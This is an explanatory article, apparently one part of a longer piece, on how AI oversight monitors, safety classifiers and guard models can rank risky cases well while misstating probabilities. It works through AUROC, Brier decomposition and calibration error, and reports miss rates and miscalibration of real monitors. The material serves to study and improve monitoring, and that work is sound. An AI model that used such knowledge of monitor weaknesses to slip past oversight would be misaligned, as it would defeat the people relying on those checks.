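# When AI oversight signals rank cases well but misstate the level of risk

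## What a risk score can get right and get wrong

A risk score is a number that represents how likely a case is to be harmful. Companies that run AI systems use these scores because people cannot read everything the systems receive, write and do. A program scores each message, answer or action, and people write rules for which scores mean a case should pass, go to a reviewer or be blocked.

A risk score can be right in two ways. It can rank cases correctly, with riskier cases getting higher scores. It can also be accurate as a probability, so that about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are harmful. A score can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Weather forecasters learned this long ago and measure the two separately. The difference matters in AI oversight because some decisions depend only on the ranking, while others depend on the score itself.

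### Where the scores come from

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, carries out commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a second model monitors the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. This monitor either allows or blocks an action, which is in effect a score with two values. Other monitoring uses finer scales. Anthropic also had a model grade flagged sessions from 0 to 10 for severity, where 7 stood for damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Because the grade measures severity, a 7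 does not mean a 70% chance of harm.

Safety classifiers screen a model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI's moderation model for developers returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as violence or self-harm. In its documentation, OpenAI calls this number the model's "confidence" and suggests using the results to filter content, send a request for review or act against an account. It also warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. The filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters* produce a "probability" score, which Google divides into four levels from negligible to high, and the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts. Google scores severity separately, since content can be unlikely to be harmful but very harmful if it is. From here on, "risk" means only the probability that content is harmful.

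Some systems use the stated probability directly. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a classifier named Jev in front of a small language model. Prompts with a stated probability of harm below 0.30 went straight to the model, and those at 0.90 or above got no answer. For the prompts in between, the model wrote a reply and Jev checked it before release. The share of harmful prompts that received an answer fell from 73.2% without the filter to 5.6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 4.0%. These results are useful, but they do not show whether nine in ten prompts given a probability of 0.90 are harmful. If Jev had reported quite different probabilities in the same order, and the researchers had moved the cut-offs to match, the system would have handled every prompt the same way.

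A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is, usually as an estimate of what people would prefer. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), developers use these numbers in the later stages of training to pick good responses for a training set and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and at the time of use to choose the best of several candidate answers. The scale is less fixed than a classifier's. In the dominant Bradley-Terry method, the *difference* between two rewards predicts which response people will prefer, so the absolute value has "no intrinsic probabilistic meaning" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Adding 3 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would not change how those answers compare with each other, but it could change which answers remain when a developer pools many prompts and keeps the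 highest-scoring 30%. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sets out to measure this problem.

### Ten thousand sessions

Suppose a monitor looks at 10,000 sessions of an AI agent, 100 of which are harmful. It sorts the sessions into three groups and assigns the same risk estimate to every session in a group.

| Group | Sessions | Stated risk | Harmful sessions | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
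| A | 9,000 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.1% |
| B | 900 | 0.40 | 36 | 4% |
| C | 100 | 0.95 | 55 | 55% |
| All | 10,000 | | 100 | 1% |

A score's order is how it ranks cases from least to most risky, whatever numbers it uses. Here the score orders the groups correctly, since harm is 40 times as common in B as in A, and nearly 14 times as common in C as in B. A score's level is the absolute probability it gives, or that people take it to give. Here the level is wrong in every group. The stated risk is 50 times the true risk in A, 10 times in B, and less than twice in C, so dividing all the scores by one number would not correct them.

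The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually harmful, which is 1% in this example. It can differ greatly between a test and real use. In the study by Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 720 of the 970 prompts (74%) were harmful, and few services would see a share that high in ordinary traffic.

To act on the scores, someone has to choose a cut-off. If the operator flags only group C, the monitor catches 55 of the 100 harmful sessions, a detection rate of 55%. It also flags 45 of the 9,900 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.45%. Flagging group B as well raises the detection rate to 91% and the false-alarm rate to 9.2%. Meteorologists call the detection rate the hit rate. They also use a "false alarm ratio", which the reference site *Forecast verification* defines as the share of flags that turn out wrong. This ratio is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, but with only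 group C flagged, the ratio is 45% and the rate is under half a percent.

Real monitors show the same trade between catching more and disturbing more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter that errs towards blocking stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter stopped. Together the two stages stop only 0.4% of harmless actions, but they miss 17% of the dangerous ones, which is a detection rate of 83%. (The detection figure is rough, since it rests on 52 real incidents.)

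The detection rate is measured only on dangerous actions and the false-alarm rate only on harmless ones, so neither gives the chance that a blocked action was dangerous. That chance also depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. With a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about two blocks in three would be correct if one action in 100 were dangerous, but only about one in six if one action in 1,000 were, even though the monitor would be equally good at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

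### One number for the order

A detection rate and a false-alarm rate describe a single cut-off. To judge the whole ranking, researchers plot the two rates against each other for every possible cut-off and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate harmful from harmless cases.

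The area has a second meaning that is easier to work with, and Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, give it in their review of the standard theory. Draw one harmful case and one harmless case at random. The AUROC is the chance that the harmful one has the higher score, with a tie counting half:

AUROC = (pairs with the harmful case higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

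Scores that rank cases perfectly have an AUROC of 1, and scores unrelated to harm have an AUROC of 0.5. The example has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 pairs.

- The harmful session has the higher score in 865,701 pairs. Of these, 542,025 set a harmful session in C against a harmless one in A or B, and 323,676 set a harmful session in B against a harmless one in A.
- The two sessions tie in 114,498 pairs, because they sit in the same group. Group A alone accounts for 80,919 of these ties: its nine harmful sessions have the same score as 8,991 harmless ones.
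- The harmful session has the lower score in the remaining 9,801 pairs.

So the AUROC is (865,701 + 57,249) ÷ 990,000, or 0.932. The monitor ranks sessions well, but someone who saw only that figure wouldn't know that 96% of the sessions it gives a 40% risk are harmless.

The calculation used only the order of the two scores in each pair, not the stated risks of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.95 themselves. This is true of AUROC in general. Applying a strictly increasing function, one that always turns a larger number into a larger number, to every score keeps each harmful case above, level with or below the same harmless cases as before. Every pair therefore contributes the same amount to the sum, and the AUROC stays the same. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof and adds that the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability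 and outcome, can change under such a function.

The monitor's AUROC would therefore be 0.932 whether it reported the true risks of 0.001, 0.04 and 0.55 or reported 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, which are far too high for a population in which 99% of sessions are harmless. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which deals with medical prediction, states that the measure "entirely disregards calibration". Gneiting and Walz conclude more mildly that AUROC measures *potential* predictive ability, and that finding a score's actual value in an application takes different methods. Their wording seems better, because a high AUROC is still information about what the score could do once someone has corrected its numbers.

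A strictly increasing adjustment of the scores keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot improve a poor ranking. When the ranking is poor, *proxymate* (2026) recommends replacing the score through retraining, new inputs or another model.

"Strictly" matters because a rule that gives two different scores the same label creates ties, which can change the AUROC. If the operator labeled both groups B and C "high", the AUROC would fall from 0.932 to 0.909. Merging A and B instead would lower it to 0.773, because 36 harmful sessions would no longer stand out from the many others sharing their label. Merging raises the AUROC only where the groups were already in the wrong order. Google merges scores in this way when it divides its probability score into four levels.

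### The opposite monitor

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, write the condition for each group of people they study; for a single population it reads

P(harmful | score = r) = r, for every value r that the score takes.

Calibration can only be judged over a set of cases. A single session is either harmful or harmless, so its outcome can't show that a stated risk of 0.40 was wrong. Among 900 sessions with a stated risk of 0.40, about 360 should be harmful, but only 36 are, so the score overstates the risk.

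Suppose a second monitor gives each of the same 10,000 sessions a risk of 0.01. Exactly 1% of the sessions are harmful, so this monitor is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell any session from another. All 990,000 pairs are ties, the AUROC is 0.5, and any cut-off flags either every session or none. Its calibration is also fragile, because if the number of harmful sessions doubled next month, the stated 0.01 would be half the true rate.

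Petersen and colleagues use the same kind of constant model to argue that calibration and discrimination are "fully orthogonal". Their reverse case is a model that returns a number slightly below 0.5 for every harmless case and slightly above 0.5 for every harmful one. It sorts the cases perfectly, but nearly all its probabilities are off by about a half. They call this model maximally miscalibrated, but scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would sort just as well and be further from the truth wherever harm is rare. "Fully orthogonal" is also slightly too strong, because a higher number in a perfectly calibrated score always goes with a higher rate of harm. Such a score can be useless for sorting, but it cannot sort backwards. Even so, they are right that a good result on one property is no evidence of a good result on the other.

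The operator then has two flawed monitors, one that overstates every risk but ranks sessions well, and one that gets the overall rate exactly right but cannot rank sessions at all. The operator may have a team that can read 100 sessions a day, a rule that blocks anything with a stated risk above 30%, and a manager who wants to know how many harmful sessions to expect next month. For which of these three purposes would each monitor be unreliable?

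## How weather forecasters separate calibration from resolution

Meteorologists were grading probability forecasts decades before anyone built a monitor for an AI agent. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed what is now called the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who is always certain scores 0 if always right and 1 if always wrong.

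The monitor that sorts 10,000 sessions into three groups has a Brier score of 0.02226, while the monitor that gives every session a risk of 0.01 scores 0.0099. Lower is better, so a monitor that doesn't distinguish between sessions scores more than twice as well as one with an AUROC of 0.932. That comparison is correct for the numbers the two monitors issued, but a single total doesn't show whether a bad score comes from ranking the sessions badly or from misstating the level of risk, and the two problems have different remedies. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the total.

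### Murphy's three terms

Put all cases with the same stated probability into one group. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = the sum over all groups of (n/N) × (p − f)²
- resolution = the sum over all groups of (n/N) × (f − b)²
- uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Here N is the total number of cases, n is the number in the group, p is the probability stated for the group, f is the share of the group that turned out harmful, and b is the base rate.

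The reliability term grows as stated probabilities move away from observed frequencies, so despite its name, a larger value is worse. It is zero for a calibrated score. Resolution grows as the groups' harm rates move away from the base rate, and it lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on how common harm is, so no monitor can change it.

| Group | Share of sessions | Stated risk | True risk | Part of reliability | Part of resolution |
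|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00216 | 0.00007 |
| B | 9% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01166 | 0.00008 |
| C | 1% | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.00160 | 0.00292 |
| All | | | | 0.01542 | 0.00307 |

Uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the three terms total 0.02226 (0.02225 using the rounded figures). The constant monitor has only one group, in which p, f and b are all 0.01. Its reliability and resolution are therefore both zero, so its total equals the uncertainty, 0.0099.

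In the table, Group B accounts for three quarters of the miscalibration. Group C supplies 95% of the resolution, although it contains only one session in a hundred. Group A has the worst ratio of stated to true risk, fifty to one, yet it adds only 14% of the reliability term, because the Brier score depends on differences and the difference between 0.05 and 0.001 is small. The reliability term can therefore be small even when low risks are misstated by a large ratio.

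### Three forecasts for the same sessions

Murphy's derivation was long. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert reaches the same result by comparing three forecasts for the same cases. The first is the forecast as issued. The second is a recalibrated forecast, which replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group. The third is a constant forecast, which gives every case the base rate.

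| | Issued | Recalibrated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Group B | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Group C | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.02226 | 0.00683 | 0.00990 |

Write B for the Brier score. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

B(issued) = [B(issued) − B(recalibrated)] − [B(constant) − B(recalibrated)] + B(constant)

This equation holds for any three numbers. Siegert points out that the two brackets and the last term are exactly Murphy's reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

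To see why, take a single group of n cases, of which a share f is harmful, and suppose a forecaster gives them all the same probability x. The squared errors add up to

n × f × (1 − x)² + n × (1 − f) × x² = n × (x − f)² + n × f × (1 − f)

The last part does not contain x, so it stays the same whatever single number is stated for the group. The part with (x − f)² is zero when x equals f, so the recalibrated forecast is the best one available for these groups. Stating p instead of f adds n × (p − f)² to the squared error. Summed over the groups and divided by N, these additions give the reliability term. In group B, for instance, the squared errors add up to 151.2, and 116.64 of that comes from stating 0.40 instead of 0.04. Stating the base rate b instead of f adds n × (b − f)², and the same sum and division give resolution. Treating all cases as one group with x = f = b leaves an average squared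 error of b × (1 − b), which is the uncertainty term.

The reliability term is how much recalibration would improve the Brier score, and resolution is how much the recalibrated forecast improves on forecasting the base rate alone. Recalibrating the three-group monitor lowers its score from 0.02226 to 0.00683 without changing how it ranks cases. The new score is 31% below the constant monitor's 0.0099.

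A forecast therefore beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. One group of badly miscalibrated forecasts can be enough to erase that advantage. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example with six equally common levels of true risk: 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.55. The forecaster states the first five correctly but says 1 when the risk is 0.55. Resolution is 0.0292 and reliability is 0.0338, so always forecasting the base rate of 0.30 scores better, even though the forecaster ranks the six levels perfectly.

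Separating calibration from resolution can also show that recalibration would be pointless. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, applied a general version of the decomposition to forecasts of inflation and economic growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The forecasts for the next quarter were much worse than those for the current quarter, but they showed no sign of miscalibration. They were worse because they had less resolution, which recalibration could not have increased.

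The constant forecast is easy to beat, however, so Siegert recommends comparing a forecast with whatever people would use if they didn't have it. For European summer temperatures, he replaced the long-term average as the baseline with a simple forecast based on the previous summer, and the measured resolution (on a related score for temperatures) fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. Similarly, an operator who already knows that agents with access to production databases cause most of the harm should ask how much a monitor adds to that knowledge, because comparing the monitor with the overall base rate would overstate its value.

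### Reading a reliability diagram

Meteorologists usually view these quantities on a graph with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Each point represents a group of forecasts, and a small histogram shows how many forecasts are in each group. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal when the stated probabilities are too high and above it when they are too low.

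The three-group monitor has points at (0.05, 0.001), (0.40, 0.04) and (0.95, 0.55), all below the diagonal. The reliability term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases. Resolution is the same weighted average, but with distances measured to a horizontal line at the base rate. A flat row of points therefore has almost no resolution, wherever it lies.

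Some diagrams include a "no skill" line halfway between the diagonal and the base-rate line. *Forecast verification* explains that points between this line and the diagonal help a forecast beat the base rate. At a stated risk of 0.95, the no-skill line is at 0.48, so group C, at 0.55, helps. Groups A and B fall on the other side of the line and do not. When harm is rare, the diagram can make a large error easy to overlook. Group A's fiftyfold error appears as a gap of about 0.05 in the bottom left corner, where 90% of the sessions are.

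### Other scores split the same way

Siegert's identity does not depend on squared errors, so one could write it for any score, but its terms are meaningful only if the score is proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is q cannot improve their expected score by stating a different probability. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability makes their expected score worse.

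The Brier score is strictly proper because, as the formula for a single group shows, the expected error is smallest only at x = f. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not proper. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.3 expects an absolute error of 0.42 if they state 0.3, but only 0.30 if they state 0. Under that rule, forecasters could score better by claiming false certainty, and a recalibrated forecast could score worse than the issued one.

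*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and reliability, for any finite number of outcomes. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had shown this for two outcomes in 1982, though few atmospheric scientists seem to have noticed. The best-known alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the three-group monitor scores 0.110 as issued and 0.029 after recalibration, compared with 0.056 for the constant monitor.

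The conclusion is the same as before, but Group A now accounts for 52% of the reliability term instead of 14%, because the logarithmic score is much more sensitive to ratios. The scoring rule therefore partly determines how badly calibrated a monitor is, and where.

Bröcker warns that if two forecasts are miscalibrated, their scores alone don't show which contains more information, even when one could be computed from the other. Bad calibration can erase the more informative forecast's entire advantage. This warning applies to the two monitors as well.

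### Resolution, discrimination and sharpness

Measuring resolution means grouping sessions by score and finding what share of each group was harmful. Measuring discrimination means grouping sessions by outcome and comparing the scores of the harmful and harmless ones. Hebling Vieira (2026) presents both approaches side by side in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*. In the example, the average stated risk is 0.67 for harmful sessions and 0.085 for harmless ones. Bröcker (2014) argues in *Resolution and discrimination* that both properties depend on the statistical dependence between forecast and outcome, so a forecast with no resolution also has no discrimination, and vice versa.

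"Discrimination" has a broad sense there, covering any difference between the scores of the two kinds of session. The AUROC is narrower because it also depends on which kind scores higher. A monitor that is always exactly wrong would state 0 for every harmful session and 1 for every harmless one. Its AUROC of 0 and Brier score of 1 would both be the worst possible. But its scores would separate the two kinds of session perfectly, so its resolution would equal the uncertainty, 0.0099, which is the highest possible value. All of the error would be in the reliability term. Pohle gives a milder example, a forecaster who knows the size of a coming deviation but always reverses the sign. This forecaster has the same resolution as one who gets the sign right, but a mean squared error of 5 instead of 1.

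An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't rule out resolution either. Suppose a monitor gives 100 sessions a very low score, 100 a very high score and 9,800 a score in between. Half of the sessions at each extreme are harmful, and none in the middle are. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, but the resolution is 0.0049, which is higher than the three-group monitor's 0.00307. The scores contain a good deal of information about which sessions are harmful, but a rule that flags everything above a cut-off will miss half of the harmful sessions unless it also flags the middle.

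Relabelling scores leaves resolution unchanged as long as different scores stay different. Even if the monitor swapped the labels of A and C, the groups would have the same harm rates as before. Merging groups, however, can lower resolution. Bröcker shows that a forecast computed from another forecast cannot have higher resolution than the original. For the Brier score, his formula gives the loss from merging as the average squared distance between the old groups' harm rates and the merged group's rate.

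| Groups | AUROC | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 0.932 | 0.00307 |
| B and C merged | 0.909 | 0.00073 |
| A and B merged | 0.773 | 0.00295 |

Merging B and C hardly affects the AUROC but removes three quarters of the resolution, because it pools the 100 sessions with a 55% risk with 900 that have a 4% risk. Merging A and B lowers the AUROC a great deal and the resolution hardly at all. The AUROC compares pairs of one harmful and one harmless session, and in most pairs the harmless session comes from the huge group A. Resolution depends on the squared distance between each group's risk and the base rate, and only C's risk is far from the base rate. When harm is rare and there are few score levels, the two measures can therefore rank the same options in opposite orders, although meteorologists often treat them as near substitutes.

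Sharpness is the tendency to state probabilities near 0 or 1. It is a property of the forecasts alone, and one can measure it without knowing a single outcome. A monitor that gives each session a 0 or a 1 by tossing a coin is as sharp as possible and has no resolution. If a forecast is calibrated, the two coincide, because each stated probability then equals its group's harm rate, and the variance of the stated probabilities *is* the resolution. The three-group monitor's stated risks have a variance of 0.0175, nearly six times its resolution, so most of its apparent confidence has nothing behind it. (The word is slippery. Some authors, Hebling Vieira among them, follow an older usage in which "sharpness" means uncertainty minus resolution.)

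Forecasters often make their forecasts too sharp without meaning to. Pohle considers a forecaster who takes noisy information at face value. If the noise has half the variance of the true signal, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.5. Two thirds of the increase is lost resolution, and one third is miscalibration from treating noise as signal. Recalibration moves every forecast towards the average, which removes only the error from miscalibration. Noise can therefore damage both the order and the level of forecasts, even though the two are separate properties.

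### The dispute over ROC curves

The ROC curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, and the AUROC is the area under it. Ian Mason brought the curve into meteorology in the early 1980s from the work of the psychologist John Swets. It became popular, and meteorologists then disagreed about how much weight to give it.

Supporters of the curve accept that it does not measure bias. *Forecast verification* describes it as a measure of "potential usefulness" because a biased forecast with a good curve may only need calibration. The paper adds that a reliability diagram can show what the curve leaves out. A 2003 textbook edited by Ian Jolliffe and David Stephenson took a similar view.

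*Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification* (Glahn, 2004) is a review of that textbook by a veteran of the US National Weather Service. Glahn calls the indifference to calibration a "major deficiency" because badly calibrated forecasts can score as high as well-calibrated ones. He thinks the textbook confuses the developer's job of finding out what a system could do after improvement with the verifier's job of judging forecasts that people have already received. When some contributors suggest rescuing forecasts with negative skill by reversing their labels, he replies that usually "we do not have the luxury of changing the forecasts we are verifying".

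The supporters can answer that users will notice a bias and adjust for it. Glahn calls this "a dangerous game" unless the forecasts come from an objective system whose characteristics will hold in the future. If the provider notices the same bias and removes it, the user's adjustment introduces a new error. Suppose the operator of the three-group monitor has learned to read 0.05 as 0.001 and 0.40 as 0.04. The provider then corrects the monitor, which now reports 0.04 for group B. The operator's table has no entry for 0.04, so the operator uses the nearest one, 0.05, and reads a true risk of 4% as 0.1%.

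Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Comments on “Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification”*, welcomed the review as perceptive and said its points deserved wider debate. Leutbecher (2024) still draws the distinction in *Ensemble Verification I*, a training course at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. He warns that a forecast's actual value may differ from its potential value, and lists uncalibrated raw forecasts among the reasons.

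Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can still recalibrate the scores. A developer choosing between two classifiers, with labeled data and time to calibrate the better one, can reasonably start with the AUROC. An operator who has to act on a vendor's scores tomorrow is in the position Glahn describes. His condition for safe adjustment is that the system is automatic and stays the same. AI monitors are automatic, but the second part is harder to meet when providers replace their models, and OpenAI warns that score-based policies may need recalibration after an upgrade. Glahn's objection also applies to resolution, since the 0.00683 that the three-group monitor could reach is only potential until someone recalibrates its scores.

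### Estimating the terms from real data

The example has only three scores and a known harm rate for each. Real monitors may give almost every case its own score, and an evaluator sees a limited sample.

If every score is unique, each group contains one case, and its observed frequency is that case's outcome. The recalibrated forecast is then perfect, and even random numbers appear to have full resolution. The usual remedy is to sort scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat each bin as one group with its average score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that Murphy's three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Two more terms are needed, one for the variance of the scores within each bin and one for how scores and outcomes vary together within each bin. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in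 the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score when there were few bins. Both reliability and resolution tended to grow with the number of bins, so two evaluators who use different bins can report different calibration for the same monitor.

The method of recalibration matters in the same way. Siegert took forecasts of whether Europe would be warmer than the year before, for 27 summers. The reliability term was 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a smooth fitted curve. Each bin held only four to eight summers, so much of the larger figure may well be due to chance.

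Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, state the decomposition for isotonic regression, which needs no bins and fits a curve that may rise or stay level but never fall. This changes what resolution means, because such a curve cannot reverse the always-wrong monitor's scores. That monitor now has a resolution of zero, which is closer to what an operator would want to know about it.

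Small samples inflate both the reliability and resolution terms. The harm rate observed in a group differs somewhat from the true rate by chance, which on average moves it further from both the stated probability and the base rate. The monitor therefore looks worse calibrated and more informative than it is. The total Brier score doesn't reveal these two errors because they largely cancel. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* notes that the standard calculation therefore makes the score achievable through recalibration look better than it is.

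Chris Ferro and Thomas Fricker proposed a correction in 2012. It subtracts (n/N) × f × (1 − f) ÷ (n − 1) from both terms for each group with more than one case, and adds a small amount back to resolution. In Siegert's artificial example with 250 forecasts, the uncorrected resolution was too high by 0.0032 on average, about a tenth of its true value, and the correction removed nine tenths of that error. For the three-group monitor, the expected excess is negligible with 10,000 sessions, but with 1,000 it would be about 0.0003, nearly a tenth of the resolution.

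The correction removes most of the bias but does not reduce the scatter. Siegert also studied more than 3,000 daily forecasts, covering ten years, of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above normal. The corrected reliability term was 0.0004, plus or minus 0.0009 (two standard deviations), so even that much data could not distinguish the forecasts from perfectly calibrated ones.

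When events are rare, even a useless monitor can have a low Brier score. A monitor that assigns zero risk to every session detects nothing, yet it scores 0.01 when 1% of sessions are harmful and 0.001 when 0.1% are. The usual correction is the Brier skill score, 1 − (Brier score ÷ uncertainty), which is 0 for a forecast that always gives the base rate and 1 for a perfect forecast. The three-group monitor has a skill score of −1.25 before recalibration and 0.31 after.

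The skill score still depends on how rare harm is. Suppose the monitor sorts harmful and harmless sessions exactly as before, but only one session in a thousand is harmful. The AUROC remains 0.932, but the share of harmful sessions in group C falls from 55% to 11%, and the skill score is only 0.06 even after a fresh recalibration. The skill score also becomes hard to measure, because a test of 1,000 such sessions has a 37% chance of containing no harmful sessions, which would make the uncertainty zero and the skill score undefined.

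## How well safety classifiers and monitors are calibrated

The three-group monitor is hypothetical, but researchers have looked for the same fault in real safety classifiers. They usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is closely related to Murphy's reliability term.

### Expected calibration error

An evaluator sorts cases into bins by stated probability, most often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average stated probability p with its observed frequency f:

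ECE = the sum over all bins of (n/N) × |p − f|

The absolute value bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. The reliability term averages the squares of the same gaps. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and the monitor that gives every session a risk of 0.01 achieves it.

The three-group monitor has an ECE of 0.9 × 0.049 + 0.09 × 0.36 + 0.01 × 0.40, or about 8%. According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an ECE above 10% typically counts as poor calibration. The monitor would fall below this threshold despite its fiftyfold error in group A because ECE, like the reliability term, depends on the differences between predicted and observed rates, not their ratios.

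Many studies, including that one, use a second version of ECE, which compares the classifier's confidence in its answer with the share of answers that were right, rather than the probability of harm with the harm rate. A stated risk of 0.05 becomes "harmless" with 95% confidence, and a stated risk of 0.95 becomes "harmful" with 95% confidence. Groups A and C of the three-group monitor therefore fall in the same bin, where 99.4% of the 9,100 answers are right. By this measure the monitor looks slightly *under*confident, because the 45 false alarms in group C are averaged with 9,000 easy cases.

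Chance raises the ECE in small samples, as it does the reliability term. If 20 cases have a stated risk of 0.30 and a true risk of 30%, the observed frequency will differ from 0.30 by about 8 percentage points on average. With 2,000 such cases, the average difference is 0.8 points.

An ECE from a small sample therefore needs to be compared with the ECE a perfectly calibrated score would get on the same number of cases. To estimate that value, the evaluator keeps the scores but draws new outcomes at random, giving a case scored 0.30 a 30% chance of being labeled harmful, then computes the ECE and repeats the process 1,000 times. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 31 benchmarks, most with a few hundred cases or fewer, and the median value was 0.074. An ECE of 0.07 on a benchmark of that size may be due to chance alone.

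### Overconfident guard models

Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 public data sets. These models output a word rather than a number, so the researchers took the probabilities each model assigned to the possible words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They left out commercial moderation services because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities.

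The guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama-Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. The guards were usually overconfident, and several gave most of their answers with 90% to 100% confidence. The error also depended heavily on the data set. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a data set from OpenAI and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

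On prompts that attackers had designed to get past safeguards, WildGuard's decisions were mostly correct but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. It had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct, so it measures the decisions at a single cut-off.) If both figures are right, most of the error was, surprisingly, underconfidence, meaning that the guard's answers were correct more often than its confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the decisions were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong decisions.

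Two small experiments suggest where some of the miscalibration comes from. Given only a single space as a prompt, WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5%, while one version of Aegis-Guard put it at 29.4%, so the guards' predictions differ widely even when there is no content to classify. In the second experiment, Llama-Guard 3 classified responses that had been replaced with a space. It gave the blank response a 62.9% chance of being safe after a safe prompt but only 16.4% after an unsafe one, which shows that its score for a response depends partly on the prompt.

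The researchers then tried to correct the probabilities without retraining the guards. *Temperature scaling* uses one fitted number per model to move all its probabilities towards or away from 0.5. They fitted this number on XSTest, one of the smaller data sets, and used it for all the data sets. *Contextual calibration* needs no labels. It measures a guard's bias on a meaningless input, in this case a single space, and adjusts the guard's scores to offset it.

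| Average ECE (%) | As issued | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama-Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama-Guard, responses | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-Guard 3, responses | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard, responses | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

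Temperature scaling helped most on the data the researchers had fitted it to. Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but only from 68.1% to 66.7% on HarmBench. Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards that can judge prompts, but raised it on responses for seven of the nine guards.

WildGuard shows how the second method can go wrong. This guard gives a prompt containing only a space such a low probability of harm that the correction multiplies its odds of harm for every prompt by about 200. Its ECE then fell to 0.1% on HarmBench but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI data. The corrected guard was probably labeling almost everything harmful. A classifier that does this with full confidence has a perfect ECE on a set that contains only harmful requests, such as HarmBench.

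### Guards and general models on the same items

*Safety-Flag*, a benchmark that Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology released in July 2026, compares four guards with six general-purpose models. Hu drew about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of seven safety data sets and had every system decide whether to flag each one. The general-purpose models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came from the open-weight families Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo.

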